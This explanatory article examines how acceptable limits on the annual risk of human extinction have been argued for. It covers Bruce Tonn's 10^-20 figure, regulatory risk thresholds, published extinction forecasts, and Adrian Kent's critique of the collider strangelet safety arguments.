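# Acceptable annual risk of human extinction in the futures studies of the 2000s

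## What does it mean to call a risk of human extinction acceptable?

An acceptable risk is the highest probability of a harm that a rule or a moral argument permits someone to impose or tolerate. Governments set such limits for risks from food additives, radiation and nearby chemical plants. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (2009), the American policy scholar Bruce Tonn asked what the limit should be for human extinction. He started from three moral duties that people alive now may owe to future generations, and derived limits at or below 10^-20, or one chance in a hundred billion billion.

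Tonn published the paper in *Futures*, a journal of "policy, planning and futures studies". Futures studies is the academic field that studies possible, probable and desirable futures, often through scenarios and surveys. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, compare the futurist's task to the physician's oath to do no harm. In their comparison, futurists press the living to meet their obligations to later generations, which include preventing extinction, leaving sustainable societies behind and keeping options open. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point out that some futurists prefer to map out several futures and the decisions that lead to each. Tonn's paper, which ends in a single tiny probability, was therefore somewhat unusual for the field.

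Tonn came to the subject from public policy and energy research. Tonn wrote *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, a companion piece on ethical standards for risk, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee. Tonn was also a professor of public policy at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and now heads Three3, a Knoxville non-profit. According to Public Health Post's *Bruce Tonn*, Three3 is best known for its work on the health benefits of making low-income homes energy-efficient. Tonn (2021) returned to extinction in a book, *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction*.

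### How safe is safe enough?

Much of the modern research on acceptable risk grew out of a 1969 paper by the engineer Chauncey Starr, who inferred what risks people accept from their behaviour. Starr assumed that a society finds a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error, so that economic and accident data reveal what it accepts. On that assumption, people accept risks they choose, such as skiing, that are about 1,000 times as great as those others impose on them. Quest Consultants still cite the ratio to industrial clients in *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”*. Trial and error cannot find an acceptable risk of extinction, because nobody would survive the first error to learn from it.

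In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge the risk, acceptable risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most current risks were too high and saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefit, but they accepted higher risks from more beneficial activities. Nine other attributes of a risk, which reduced to two underlying dimensions, helped predict how participants traded risk against benefit. Seventy-six members of one organisation are a weak basis for setting a limit, but the study makes it hard to believe that people judge acceptability by probability alone. Fischhoff later developed this point in *Acceptable Risk: A Conceptual Proposal*, which argues that acceptability also depends on who benefits, whether they consented, what compensation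 they get and what the alternatives are. Extinction scores badly on nearly all of these criteria. For example, people not yet born cannot consent to the risk or be compensated for never having lived.

Regulators still need numerical limits, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its own in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001. HSE stated in June 2025 that it has no intention of changing the principles. An annual risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below one in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, people tolerate the risk for its benefits, provided that operators keep it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE justifies the one-in-a-million limit by comparing it with everyday risks. Averaged over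 a lifetime, a person's risk of dying from any cause is about one in a hundred per year, and electricity alone adds roughly one in a million.

The same figure has a more complicated history in the United States, which *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*, an appendix to a National Academies report, traces through the Food and Drug Administration. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals, which amounted to a limit of zero. In 1973 the agency proposed a limit of one in 100 million for residues of carcinogenic drugs in meat, a number it took from two researchers, Mantel and Bryan. By 1979, after public comment and a change in the method of calculation, it had loosened the limit a hundredfold, to one in a million. The Environmental Protection Agency almost never regulates cancer risks below one in a million and almost always regulates those above one in 10,000,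 but it has repeatedly refused to set a single limit for all cases. In *The Myth of 10^-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kelly (1991) investigated the origins of the one-in-a-million standard, which many authorities by then applied to the clean-up of hazardous waste.

All of these limits apply to the risk to one person, which makes them hard to apply to extinction. Suppose that an activity has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everybody. Each person alive then runs an annual risk of one in a million, which is exactly HSE's threshold. In a world of eight billion people, the average toll is 8,000 deaths a year, the same as if each person ran that risk separately. But separate risks would kill thousands of people every year and leave everyone else alive, while the shared risk would kill nobody for a very long time, perhaps a million years, and then kill everyone. A limit on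 individual risk does not distinguish between the two cases, and it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

Regulators also consider risks to whole populations. US agencies have tolerated benzene emissions that gave the most exposed individuals a risk of one in 1,000, because the number of extra cancers in the population was insignificant. HSE instead adds a stricter test for large accidents: an industrial site should not have more than a one in 5,000 chance per year of killing 50 people or more. HSE derived this figure from a cluster of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. Extending the rule to the whole species by keeping deaths multiplied by frequency constant gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year for eight billion deaths, which is still about a hundred million times looser than Tonn's.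 HSE does not propose this extension, and warns that its criteria may not apply even to a burst dam.

In explaining its own reasoning, HSE distinguishes two approaches that recur throughout the debate on extinction. An equity-based criterion starts from a right to protection and forbids any risk above a fixed probability, whatever the benefit. This is a threshold rule, and Tonn's limits are of this kind. A utility-based criterion weighs the cost of each precaution against the harm it prevents, so it sets no maximum risk. HSE argues that the first approach pushes regulators towards unrealistic worst cases, while the second leads them to overlook hazards whose consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". HSE was writing about factories and railways, but extinction seems to fit that description at least as well as any other hazard.

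### From a yearly risk to a risk over centuries

Limits and estimates come in different units of time, and a figure that looks negligible per year may not be negligible for long. Let p be the annual extinction probability: the chance that humanity dies out in a given year, provided it has survived until then. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through t years in a row is (1 − p)^t. The chance of extinction at some point within t years is whatever remains:

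1 − (1 − p)^t

If the annual risk of extinction, p, is 0.1% every year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because humanity can go extinct only once. Humanity would have an even chance of surviving for 693 years. The risk of extinction over a thousand years is 63%, and the chance of surviving for 10,000 years is about one in 22,000.

When p × t is very small, the formula gives almost exactly p × t. This approximation is needed for p = 10^-20 because an ordinary spreadsheet rounds 1 − 10^-20 to 1 and returns a risk of zero. At that value of p, the risk is 10^-18 over a century and one in 100 billion over a billion years. It reaches 50% after about 70 billion billion years, which is about five billion times the present age of the universe.

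The one-in-a-million convention can mislead because HSE's figure is per year, while the American cancer limits cover a lifetime. Over 70 years, HSE's one in a million adds up to 70 in a million.

The formula also assumes that p stays constant. If the risk were 0.1% a year in the first century and halved each century after that, the total risk over all future time would be about 18%. With a constant annual risk, however small, extinction eventually becomes certain. So anyone who argues about an acceptable annual risk has to say how many years it covers and whether later generations can reduce it.

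### Likelihood, badness and permission

How likely extinction is, how bad it would be, and how much risk of it anyone may impose are separate questions that are easily confused. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined a risk as a set of triplets, each containing a possible event, its likelihood and its consequences, and discussed acceptability separately. Beard and colleagues also distinguish the probability of a threat from its severity, multiplying the two to get the risk, but they survey only the probability.

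Neither number determines what is permissible. A person can think extinction very unlikely and still object to a laboratory that slightly raises the risk for a trivial gain. Another might think extinction the worst thing that could happen and yet approve a dangerous project, such as a scheme to deflect asteroids, because doing nothing is more dangerous. Two people who agree on both the odds and the stakes can still disagree about what is permissible if one believes in a fixed limit on risk and the other in weighing risks against benefits. Tonn's 10^-20 is a judgment about what risk is permissible, though a reader who sees it next to the published forecasts could easily mistake it for a forecast.

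### What the estimates were, and what they are now

Those forecasts were much higher. The philosopher John Leslie, in *The End of the World* (1996), put the risk of extinction at 30% over the next five centuries. Leslie relied partly on the doomsday argument, which holds that any given human is unlikely to be among the very first to live, and that a vast future population is therefore improbable. Beard and colleagues found that versions of this argument had produced estimates as different as under 2.5% for the next 5,100 years and 20% for the next century. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that it would be misguided to put existential risk, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, below 25%. He gave no time span.

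In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of surviving to 2100, as Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* reported. This is not an estimate of extinction risk, because civilisation can fall without the species dying out. The *Stern Review* (2006), a British government study of the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year. Its economists did not intend this as a prediction, but needed a reason to give future benefits slightly less weight than present ones, and chose the possibility that nobody will be alive to enjoy them.

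Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) polled participants at a conference in Oxford that July for *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. For individual causes, the median estimates were 5% each for weapons built by molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent AI, 4% for all wars and 0.05% for the worst natural pandemic. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophe are not a random sample.

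The last column of the table runs the formula backwards, to find the constant yearly risk that would produce each figure.

| Source | Date | Event | Probability | Time span | Constant annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1996 | Human extinction | 30% | Five centuries | 0.07% |
| Bostrom | 2002 | Existential catastrophe | At least 25% | Not given | – |
| Rees | 2003 | Civilisation fails to survive | 50% | To 2100 | 0.7% |
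| *Stern Review* | 2006 | Human extinction (modelling assumption) | 0.1% | One year | 0.1% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Human extinction | 19% (median) | To 2100 | 0.2% |

When converted to a common basis, the estimates for extinction itself lie within a factor of about three of one another. This agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, since these writers read each other and none had much data. Even so, the Stern figure is 10^17 times Tonn's limit, and would still exceed it if the figure were a billion times too high. In *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, Tonn nevertheless held that the world does meet the standard for human extinction, "by chance, not by design". For any very strict standard, that can be true only if every estimate in the table is far too high.

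Later estimates have been similar. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, with AI contributing the largest share. He offered his numbers as rough orders of magnitude, and critics think those for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for a 2024 paper. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something equally bad. By 2025 researchers could say with some confidence that natural hazards pose a very small risk in any one century, but they still relied mostly on judgement to estimate the risks that people create.

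Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, complained that none of the published estimates came from a rigorous method. Seven years later, Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found no single best way to produce such numbers. They also found that researchers kept quoting weak estimates when sounder ones existed. In one case, two groups had used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

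## How did physicists first argue about a limit on extinction risk?

Ten years before Tonn's paper, physicists were arguing about how small a risk of ending the world has to be to be acceptable. Their dispute was about a particle collider, but the first number in it comes from work on the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe worked through the physics and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

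Compton's number became public in 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck interviewed him for *American Weekly*. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, but Nautilus and Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002) give three in a million.

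Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, could not find any calculation that would yield such a figure. A Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave strong physical reasons why the air would not burn, but it gave no probability and no basis for deriving one. In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

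Kent still concluded that Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck, and that three in a million was therefore roughly the highest risk Compton would accept in wartime. But Horgan reports that after a 1975 article revived the story, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, which weakens Kent's inference.

It is now settled that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. Bethe (1946) discussed the worry in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory redid the calculations in 1975. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, described a simulated explosion of 375 megatons with reaction rates set unrealistically high. Fusion in the air added less than 2.5% to its energy and then stopped. Compton's figure is therefore no guide to how dangerous the bomb was, and at most shows what risk one senior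 physicist thought acceptable.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was built to smash gold nuclei together at record energies. In July 1999, as the laboratory prepared to start it up, *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a reply to calm this fear, but mentioned another "speculative but quite respectable possibility", that such collisions might produce particles called strangelets, though he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risk, the controversy seems to have started with that reply.

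Later in July, *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), a history of such scares, describes the article itself as not inflammatory. By then, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed a committee of four physicists, including Wilczek, to look into the danger.

Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, which are heavier. Some theorists think such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, since it would gather electrons and behave like an unusual atom. A negatively charged one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, and perhaps become negative again, able to absorb another. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic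 heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, described what could happen if this continued. At about a third of a billionth of a gram, the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth. It might then consume the planet and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.

For this to happen, strange matter has to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) have to last, a collider has to be able to make them, and they have to be negatively charged. In the committee's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) argued that each of these conditions is unlikely and that theory alone was enough to rule out the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that some possible strangelets would decay too quickly to start a chain reaction.

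Both groups also wanted evidence that relied less on theory. They borrowed a method from Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who in 1983 had asked whether a collider could destabilise empty space. Cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years, so if such collisions could destroy planets or stars, astronomers should see the results. The Moon is useful evidence because it has no atmosphere to shield it and its surface contains iron. Busza and colleagues estimated that the Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei from space and iron on its surface in five billion years. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years.

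This comparison has a gap. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon only one nucleus is moving, so anything the collision produces flies off at high speed and would probably break up before doing any harm. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Some of these collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would drift into the gas from which stars form and later make the stars explode. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this the three physicists calculated that a single gold collision has a less than 10^-19 chance of making a dangerous strangelet. Multiplying by the 2 × 10^11 collisions in RHIC's planned ten years gives a bound of 2 × 10^-8, or one in 50 million. On their most pessimistic assumptions, in which a strangelet takes much longer to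 consume a star, the bound is a hundred times weaker.

### The reassurances

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But if the risk were as high as their bound permits, the collider would take an average of 500 million years to produce a strangelet capable of destroying the Earth. The chance of producing at least one in that time would be about 63%.

Busza and colleagues made a similar mistake. In the first version of their paper, they put the supernova result "a factor of 10^8 below the value required for the safety of RHIC". At that required value, RHIC would produce, on average, one dangerous strangelet in ten years. They also found "a comfortable margin of error" in lunar bounds, the weakest of which was about one in 10,000.

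In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed at how the confusion arose. If catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have received some 10,000 dangerous strangelets over its lifetime, and its chance of surviving them all would be about e^-10,000, or practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore excludes only a near-certain catastrophe, though it sounds like overwhelming evidence of safety. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, the Moon would have received one dangerous strangelet on average, and its chance of surviving would be e^-1, or 37%, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk of that size.

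After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues dropped the claims about safety margins and wrote that they did "not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". They also accepted that a strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous in a laboratory yet decay before any star could form around it, in which case the supernova argument would fail. Kent (2000) examined several such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Busza and colleagues still called the probability "negligibly small" on the assumptions they thought most realistic.

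Kent had no scientific objection to the revision, but he was troubled that, as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based on the first version. He was also troubled that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in October 2002.

### From 120 deaths to a limit of 10^-22

Kent asked whether the astronomical bounds on RHIC's risk would be reassuring enough without current theory. He did not argue that RHIC was dangerous, and wrote that the risk is exactly zero if the theory is right. To test a bound, he supposed that the true risk equals it and asked whether people would still be happy to go ahead.

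He measured the risk in expected deaths, the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With six billion people alive, a bound of 2 × 10^-8 allows 2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120 expected deaths. The table lists the expected deaths for the other bounds, using the revised figures of Busza and colleagues.

| Source | Evidence and main assumption | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths allowed |
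|---|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues | Moon; iron collisions at lower energies are a fair substitute | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues | Supernovae; strangelets destroy stars quickly | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues | Light from galaxies; strangelets destroy stars very slowly | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues | Moon; heavy nuclei needed, but lower energies will do | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
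| Busza and colleagues | Moon; RHIC's energies needed, but iron will do | 10^-5 | 60,000 |

Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would accept about ten deaths at most. A one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone should be no more acceptable than 120 certain deaths, given two assumptions common in risk analysis: people usually prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, and a disaster that kills N people is at least N times as bad as one death. Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But this multiplication is routine in risk analysis, and his objection would also apply to any industrial hazard that might kill many people at once.

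Kent next looked for an existing rule to scale up, and chose one for nuclear waste. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required operators of a disposal site to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it fell below 10^-6 a year. Kent took a typical accident under this rule to kill about five people. The rule then tolerates about 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year. To keep that number the same when the accident kills everyone alive, the annual probability has to fall in proportion:

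5 × 10^-6 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-15

The strangelet bounds cover ten years, so Dar and colleagues' main bound comes to 2 × 10^-9 a year, two million times the limit of 10^-15 a year. Even the strictest lunar bound is 2,000 times the limit.

The last step counts the people who would never be born. Kent supposed that ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives 100 years, and humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth has left. This gives 10^10 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2 = 10^17 future lives, about ten million times the present population. Dividing 10^-15 by ten million gives a limit of 10^-22 a year. Kent saw no good reason to prefer a stranger alive today to one born later. The radiation board also required at least as much protection for people at any future time as for people today.

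The derivation therefore holds the expected number of deaths per year fixed and changes only the number of people at risk.

Kent's limit depends partly on the safety rule he started from. The board limited the risk to each individual in the exposed group, which might number a few people or a few hundred. Kent chose the figure of five deaths himself. With 300 deaths, the limit for everyone alive would be about 5 × 10^-14. HSE's rule for large industrial accidents, scaled up in the same way, gives a limit about 2,000 times looser than Kent's. Regulators did not design these rules to be consistent with each other, so the choice of rule is partly arbitrary.

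The assumed duration matters far more. Kent counted a billion years of future lives because he saw a "reasonable chance" that humanity would survive that long. But if the annual extinction probability from all other causes is 0.1%, as the Stern Review assumed, humanity lasts only about 1,000 years on average. Future lives then number about 10^11, and the limit is about 10^-16 instead of 10^-22. The limit on any new danger therefore loosens as existing dangers grow. Kent also left out people who might settle on other planets, and including them could tighten the limit with no obvious stopping point.

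Counting each death equally is the most permissive approach to risk aversion that Kent considered, so 10^-15 and 10^-22 are upper limits. He wrote that the acceptable risk should be much smaller than either, but did not say how much smaller. He also admitted that it is hard to say who is harmed when future people never exist.

### Benefits and progress

One objection to Kent's limits is that they count an experiment's possible harms but ignore its possible benefits. Kent called this only partly fair, because anyone who would refuse to run RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people has already taken its benefits into account. He conceded more for the stricter limits. An experiment might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of this need not be small compared with 10^-15, though it might also lead to unforeseen harms. Kent added that benefits could at best show that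 a risk was worth taking. They could not show that it was negligible, which is what the physicists had claimed.

This concession weakens the limits more than Kent suggests. At a risk of 10^-15 a year, the expected loss from an experiment is about six millionths of a life annually. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a discovery that saves a billion lives would save an expected thousandth of a life, well over a hundred times as much. Almost any serious research programme could claim odds like that, and nobody could check. Once benefits count, the decision depends mostly on comparing a guess about the risk with a guess about the benefit, even under a fixed limit this strict.

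Another objection is that such standards are utopian and would bring science, and much else, to a halt. Kent replied that regulators already work with limits of 10^-6, and that nobody had shown it was impossible to make the risk from a particular mechanism many orders of magnitude lower. He thought more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on the risk at RHIC a great deal. He accepted that some interesting experiments would have to wait or would never happen. He also accepted that the policy would need to be reconsidered if it proved impossible to apply consistently, but he wanted to see specific examples first.

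The RHIC case suggests that agreeing on what to assume is harder than doing more research. Busza and colleagues noted that if iron collisions at lower energies can also make strangelets, the supernova argument gives a bound of about 10^-21 over the collider's life, or 10^-22 a year, which is right at Kent's strictest limit. But if only gold collisions at full energy can make them, and the strangelets decay before stars can form, they found no fully satisfactory limit from observation alone. Whether RHIC meets Kent's limit therefore depends on a judgement about nuclear physics that could be wrong.

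Some people told Kent that a species, like a person, should not spoil its life by worrying about tiny risks. He thought this arguable, but replied that policymakers count lives because people agree more about the value of lives than about most other things. He was also unconvinced that a new risk is acceptable just because it is smaller than the risk from asteroids.

In a 2004 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Kent urged people to agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposes a hazardous experiment, and to leave the assessment to experts with no stake in the result. He thought it unlikely that people would clearly agree to treat the risk of a global catastrophe as negligible only below, "say, 10^-20". Kent gave that figure only as an example, but Tonn later argued for it, starting from duties to future generations instead of a count of deaths.

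## How did Tonn turn three obligations into a number?

Tonn wrote about duties to distant generations for about twenty years before proposing a limit on extinction risk. *Philosophical, institutional, and decision making frameworks for meeting obligations to future generations* (Tonn, 2018) cites much of this earlier work. In the late 1980s Tonn wrote about the philosophy of planning 500 years ahead, and in 1991 proposed amending the US Constitution to create a Court of Generations. Later papers covered the design of a "future-oriented government" and institutions to look after nuclear and hazardous waste sites. By 2004 Tonn's planning horizon had doubled to 1,000 years. Such horizons are less unusual at a place like Oak Ridge, which has handled nuclear material since the 1940s, than in most government offices.

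Alongside these papers on institutions, Tonn wrote about human survival, beginning with "Transcending oblivion" in 1999. Baum's *Bibliography* (2011) lists 115 works on global catastrophic risk. Tonn wrote or co-wrote 11 of them, more than anyone except Nick Bostrom, who had 13.

### Humans as guardians of life on Earth

Tonn (2002), in *Distant futures and the environment*, started from an obligation to keep Earth's life going into the distant future, even after the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Only an intelligent species could do this, and Tonn thought humans were the only candidates. Tonn assumed that evolution would probably not produce a replacement if humans died out, and that a catastrophic die-off of other species would drive humans extinct. On these assumptions, people must prevent such a die-off, whatever that requires. Tonn used the Southern Appalachians to show what this might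 mean for environmental policy.

In this argument, human survival matters because people might save the rest of Earth's life, so the case for preserving humanity would weaken if another species could do that better.

Tonn took up that possibility five years later. Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, described a thought experiment with three probabilities. Let h be the probability that humans avoid extinction and "transcend oblivion", r the probability that intelligent life evolves again if humans die out, and s the probability that the new species then succeeds, given enough time. Someone who cares only about the survival of Earth's life should favour human extinction if

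r × s > h

Tonn concluded that humans are "earth-life's best bet". The condition is hard to meet. If the new species were only as good at surviving as humans, s would equal h and r would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. The successors must be better than humans by enough to make up for the chance that they never evolve. If that chance is 50%, they must be more than twice as likely as humans to succeed.

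The case for humans is stronger than Tonn's formula suggests, because the formula treats the two attempts as alternatives. If humans carry on and fail later, another intelligent species might still evolve after them. Let q be the probability that this later species evolves and succeeds. The total chance of success if humans carry on is then h + (1 − h) × q. Suppose that h is 30%, r is 50% and s is 80%. Tonn's condition favours extinction, by 40% to 30%. But if q is 20%, carrying on gives a 44% chance of success. With these numbers, extinction gives the better chance only if q is below about 14%, as it might be if humans had used up most of the time available or ruined the biosphere before dying out.

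None of this sets a limit on risk. A reader could agree that humans are the best bet and still not know whether to tolerate an annual extinction risk of one in a million or one in 10^20.

### What the 2009 paper adds

Tonn gave the number in the 2009 paper. Its abstract calls the Fairness Criterion, the Unfinished Business Criterion and the Maintaining Options Criterion "qualitative obligations", which he uses to produce "quantitative estimates of the acceptable risk". These obligations are to future generations of people, whereas the 2002 paper started from an obligation to preserve Earth's life as a whole.

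The abstract does not give Tonn's exact definitions, the population and time span behind each estimate, or the steps from duty to probability. The calculations below, which are not Tonn's, therefore illustrate what someone would have to assume to get from each duty to a figure near 10^-20. Tonn may have assumed something else.

### Fairness between generations

The Fairness Criterion concerns fairness between present and future people. One natural way to turn it into a number is to take a level of risk that present people refuse to have imposed on them, and forbid them to impose a greater one on their descendants. Tonn seems to have had such limits in mind, since *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, the companion paper, extends a framework that covers both human extinction and "premature, involuntary human deaths from environmental risks".

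Suppose the starting point is the familiar one-in-a-million annual risk of death, 100 million people are born each year (somewhat fewer than now), and humanity would otherwise last another million years. There would then be 10^8 × 10^6 = 10^14 future people. Even with these inputs fixed, the acceptable risk of extinction depends on what the generations are supposed to share equally.

If fairness means that no individual should face a higher annual risk than people now accept, the limit on extinction risk is 10^-6 a year, regardless of how many people will live in the future.

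Fairness might instead mean that the expected number of lives lost to extinction each year should not exceed the number lost to the same individual risk today. Among eight billion people, that risk kills about 8,000 a year. If extinction would mean the loss of 10^14 future lives, the annual risk of extinction should be no more than 8,000 ÷ 10^14, or 8 × 10^-11.

The strictest version allows no greater expected loss than when a single person runs the risk. That loss is one millionth of a life a year, so the limit is

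10^-6 ÷ 10^14 = 10^-20

This matches Tonn's figure exactly, but inputs that produce a match are easy to find. The three versions all sound like fairness, yet their limits differ by a factor of 10^14. Getting 10^-20 requires adding up losses across everyone who might ever live while fixing the permitted total at what one person may risk. The version that compares individuals with individuals is arguably closer to what most people mean by fairness, and it gives no special protection against extinction.

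The table varies the inputs to the strictest version.

| Change to the illustration | Annual limit |
|---|---|
| None | 10^-20 |
| Starting limit of one in 100,000 | 10^-19 |
| Starting limit of one in ten million | 10^-21 |
| Ten million births a year | 10^-19 |
| One billion births a year | 10^-21 |
| Humanity lasts 100,000 years | 10^-19 |
| Humanity lasts ten million years | 10^-21 |
| Humanity lasts 1,000 years | 10^-17 |
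| Humanity lasts a billion years | 10^-23 |

Changing one input by a factor of ten changes the limit by a factor of ten, so if all three are wrong by that much in the same direction, the limit is wrong by a factor of 1,000. The number of births and the starting limit are each unlikely to be wrong by much more than a factor of ten, at least while people stay on Earth. The lifespan of humanity could be wrong by far more. If it were set to the 1,000 years that Tonn often used for planning, the limit would be 10^-17.

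The strictest version uses the same arithmetic as Kent's limit of 10^-22. Kent had also mentioned 10^-20 as an example, but there is little evidence that Tonn took the figure from him. In the 2018 paper Tonn cites both groups of physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider, but not Kent, though this is weak evidence about what Tonn had read nine years earlier. The two could easily have reached similar numbers independently, because dividing an ordinary safety limit by the number of people who might ever live gives a result of roughly this size.

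### Finishing what humanity has started

The Unfinished Business Criterion concerns what humanity has yet to finish. The idea had already appeared in futures studies. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, finds hints of it in eight works, including papers by the futurists Wendell Bell (1993) and Richard Slaughter (1994) and Tonn's article, where they appear on four of the nine pages. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett expressed it in 1978 as a feeling that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because the story has been exciting and some long-term endeavours are incomplete.

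Knutzen contrasts this with the more common view that extinction is bad because it prevents a great many happy lives. That view depends on the disputed claim that adding happy people makes the world better. Someone who rejects the claim can still think it bad for humanity to stop halfway through something important. Knutzen also distinguishes unfinished business from a wish to preserve what people already value. A culture that stayed the same for a million years would fulfill that wish without finishing anything.

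The business is harder to define. Knutzen argues that ending hunger or injustice cannot be the reason to keep humanity going, since those duties apply only if there are people. In Knutzen's view, the reason has to be something that makes life worth living, such as finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. Tonn's earlier papers suggest a bigger task, carrying Earth's life beyond the Earth.

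Unlike an endless series of happy lives, a task may have an end. If it takes T years and people will tolerate a probability d of dying out before they finish, the highest acceptable annual risk is about d ÷ T when the risks are small.

| Time needed to finish | Annual limit if a 1% chance of failure is tolerable | Annual limit if a one-in-a-million chance is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10^-5 | 10^-9 |
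| One million years | 10^-8 | 10^-12 |
| One billion years | 10^-11 | 10^-15 |
| 100 trillion years | 10^-16 | 10^-20 |

Only the last row comes close to Tonn's limit. A hundred trillion years is roughly when astronomers expect the last stars to burn out, about 7,000 times the present age of the universe. If the task is to find out about life elsewhere, and 1,000 years is enough, a 99% chance of finishing requires an annual risk of only one in 100,000. An annual limit of 10^-20 over the same period would keep the total chance of failure to 10^-17, far more certainty than anybody asks of any other project.

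Weighing the value of the finished task, instead of setting a tolerable chance of failure, can give a stricter limit. If finishing is worth an enormous number of lives, a tiny chance of failure is as bad as many deaths. The calculation then resembles the one for the strictest version of fairness, and the limit depends on how many lives the task is worth, which there is no obvious way to estimate.

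A duty to finish can even favour taking risks. Suppose the annual extinction probability is 0.1%, as in the Stern Review, and the business will take another 1,000 years. The chance of finishing is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A new technology that halved the time needed would raise the chance to about 61%. If introducing it carried a one-off risk of extinction, people who cared only about finishing should accept any risk up to 39%. The duty becomes a strict limit only with an added rule against risking extinction even when doing so makes finishing more likely.

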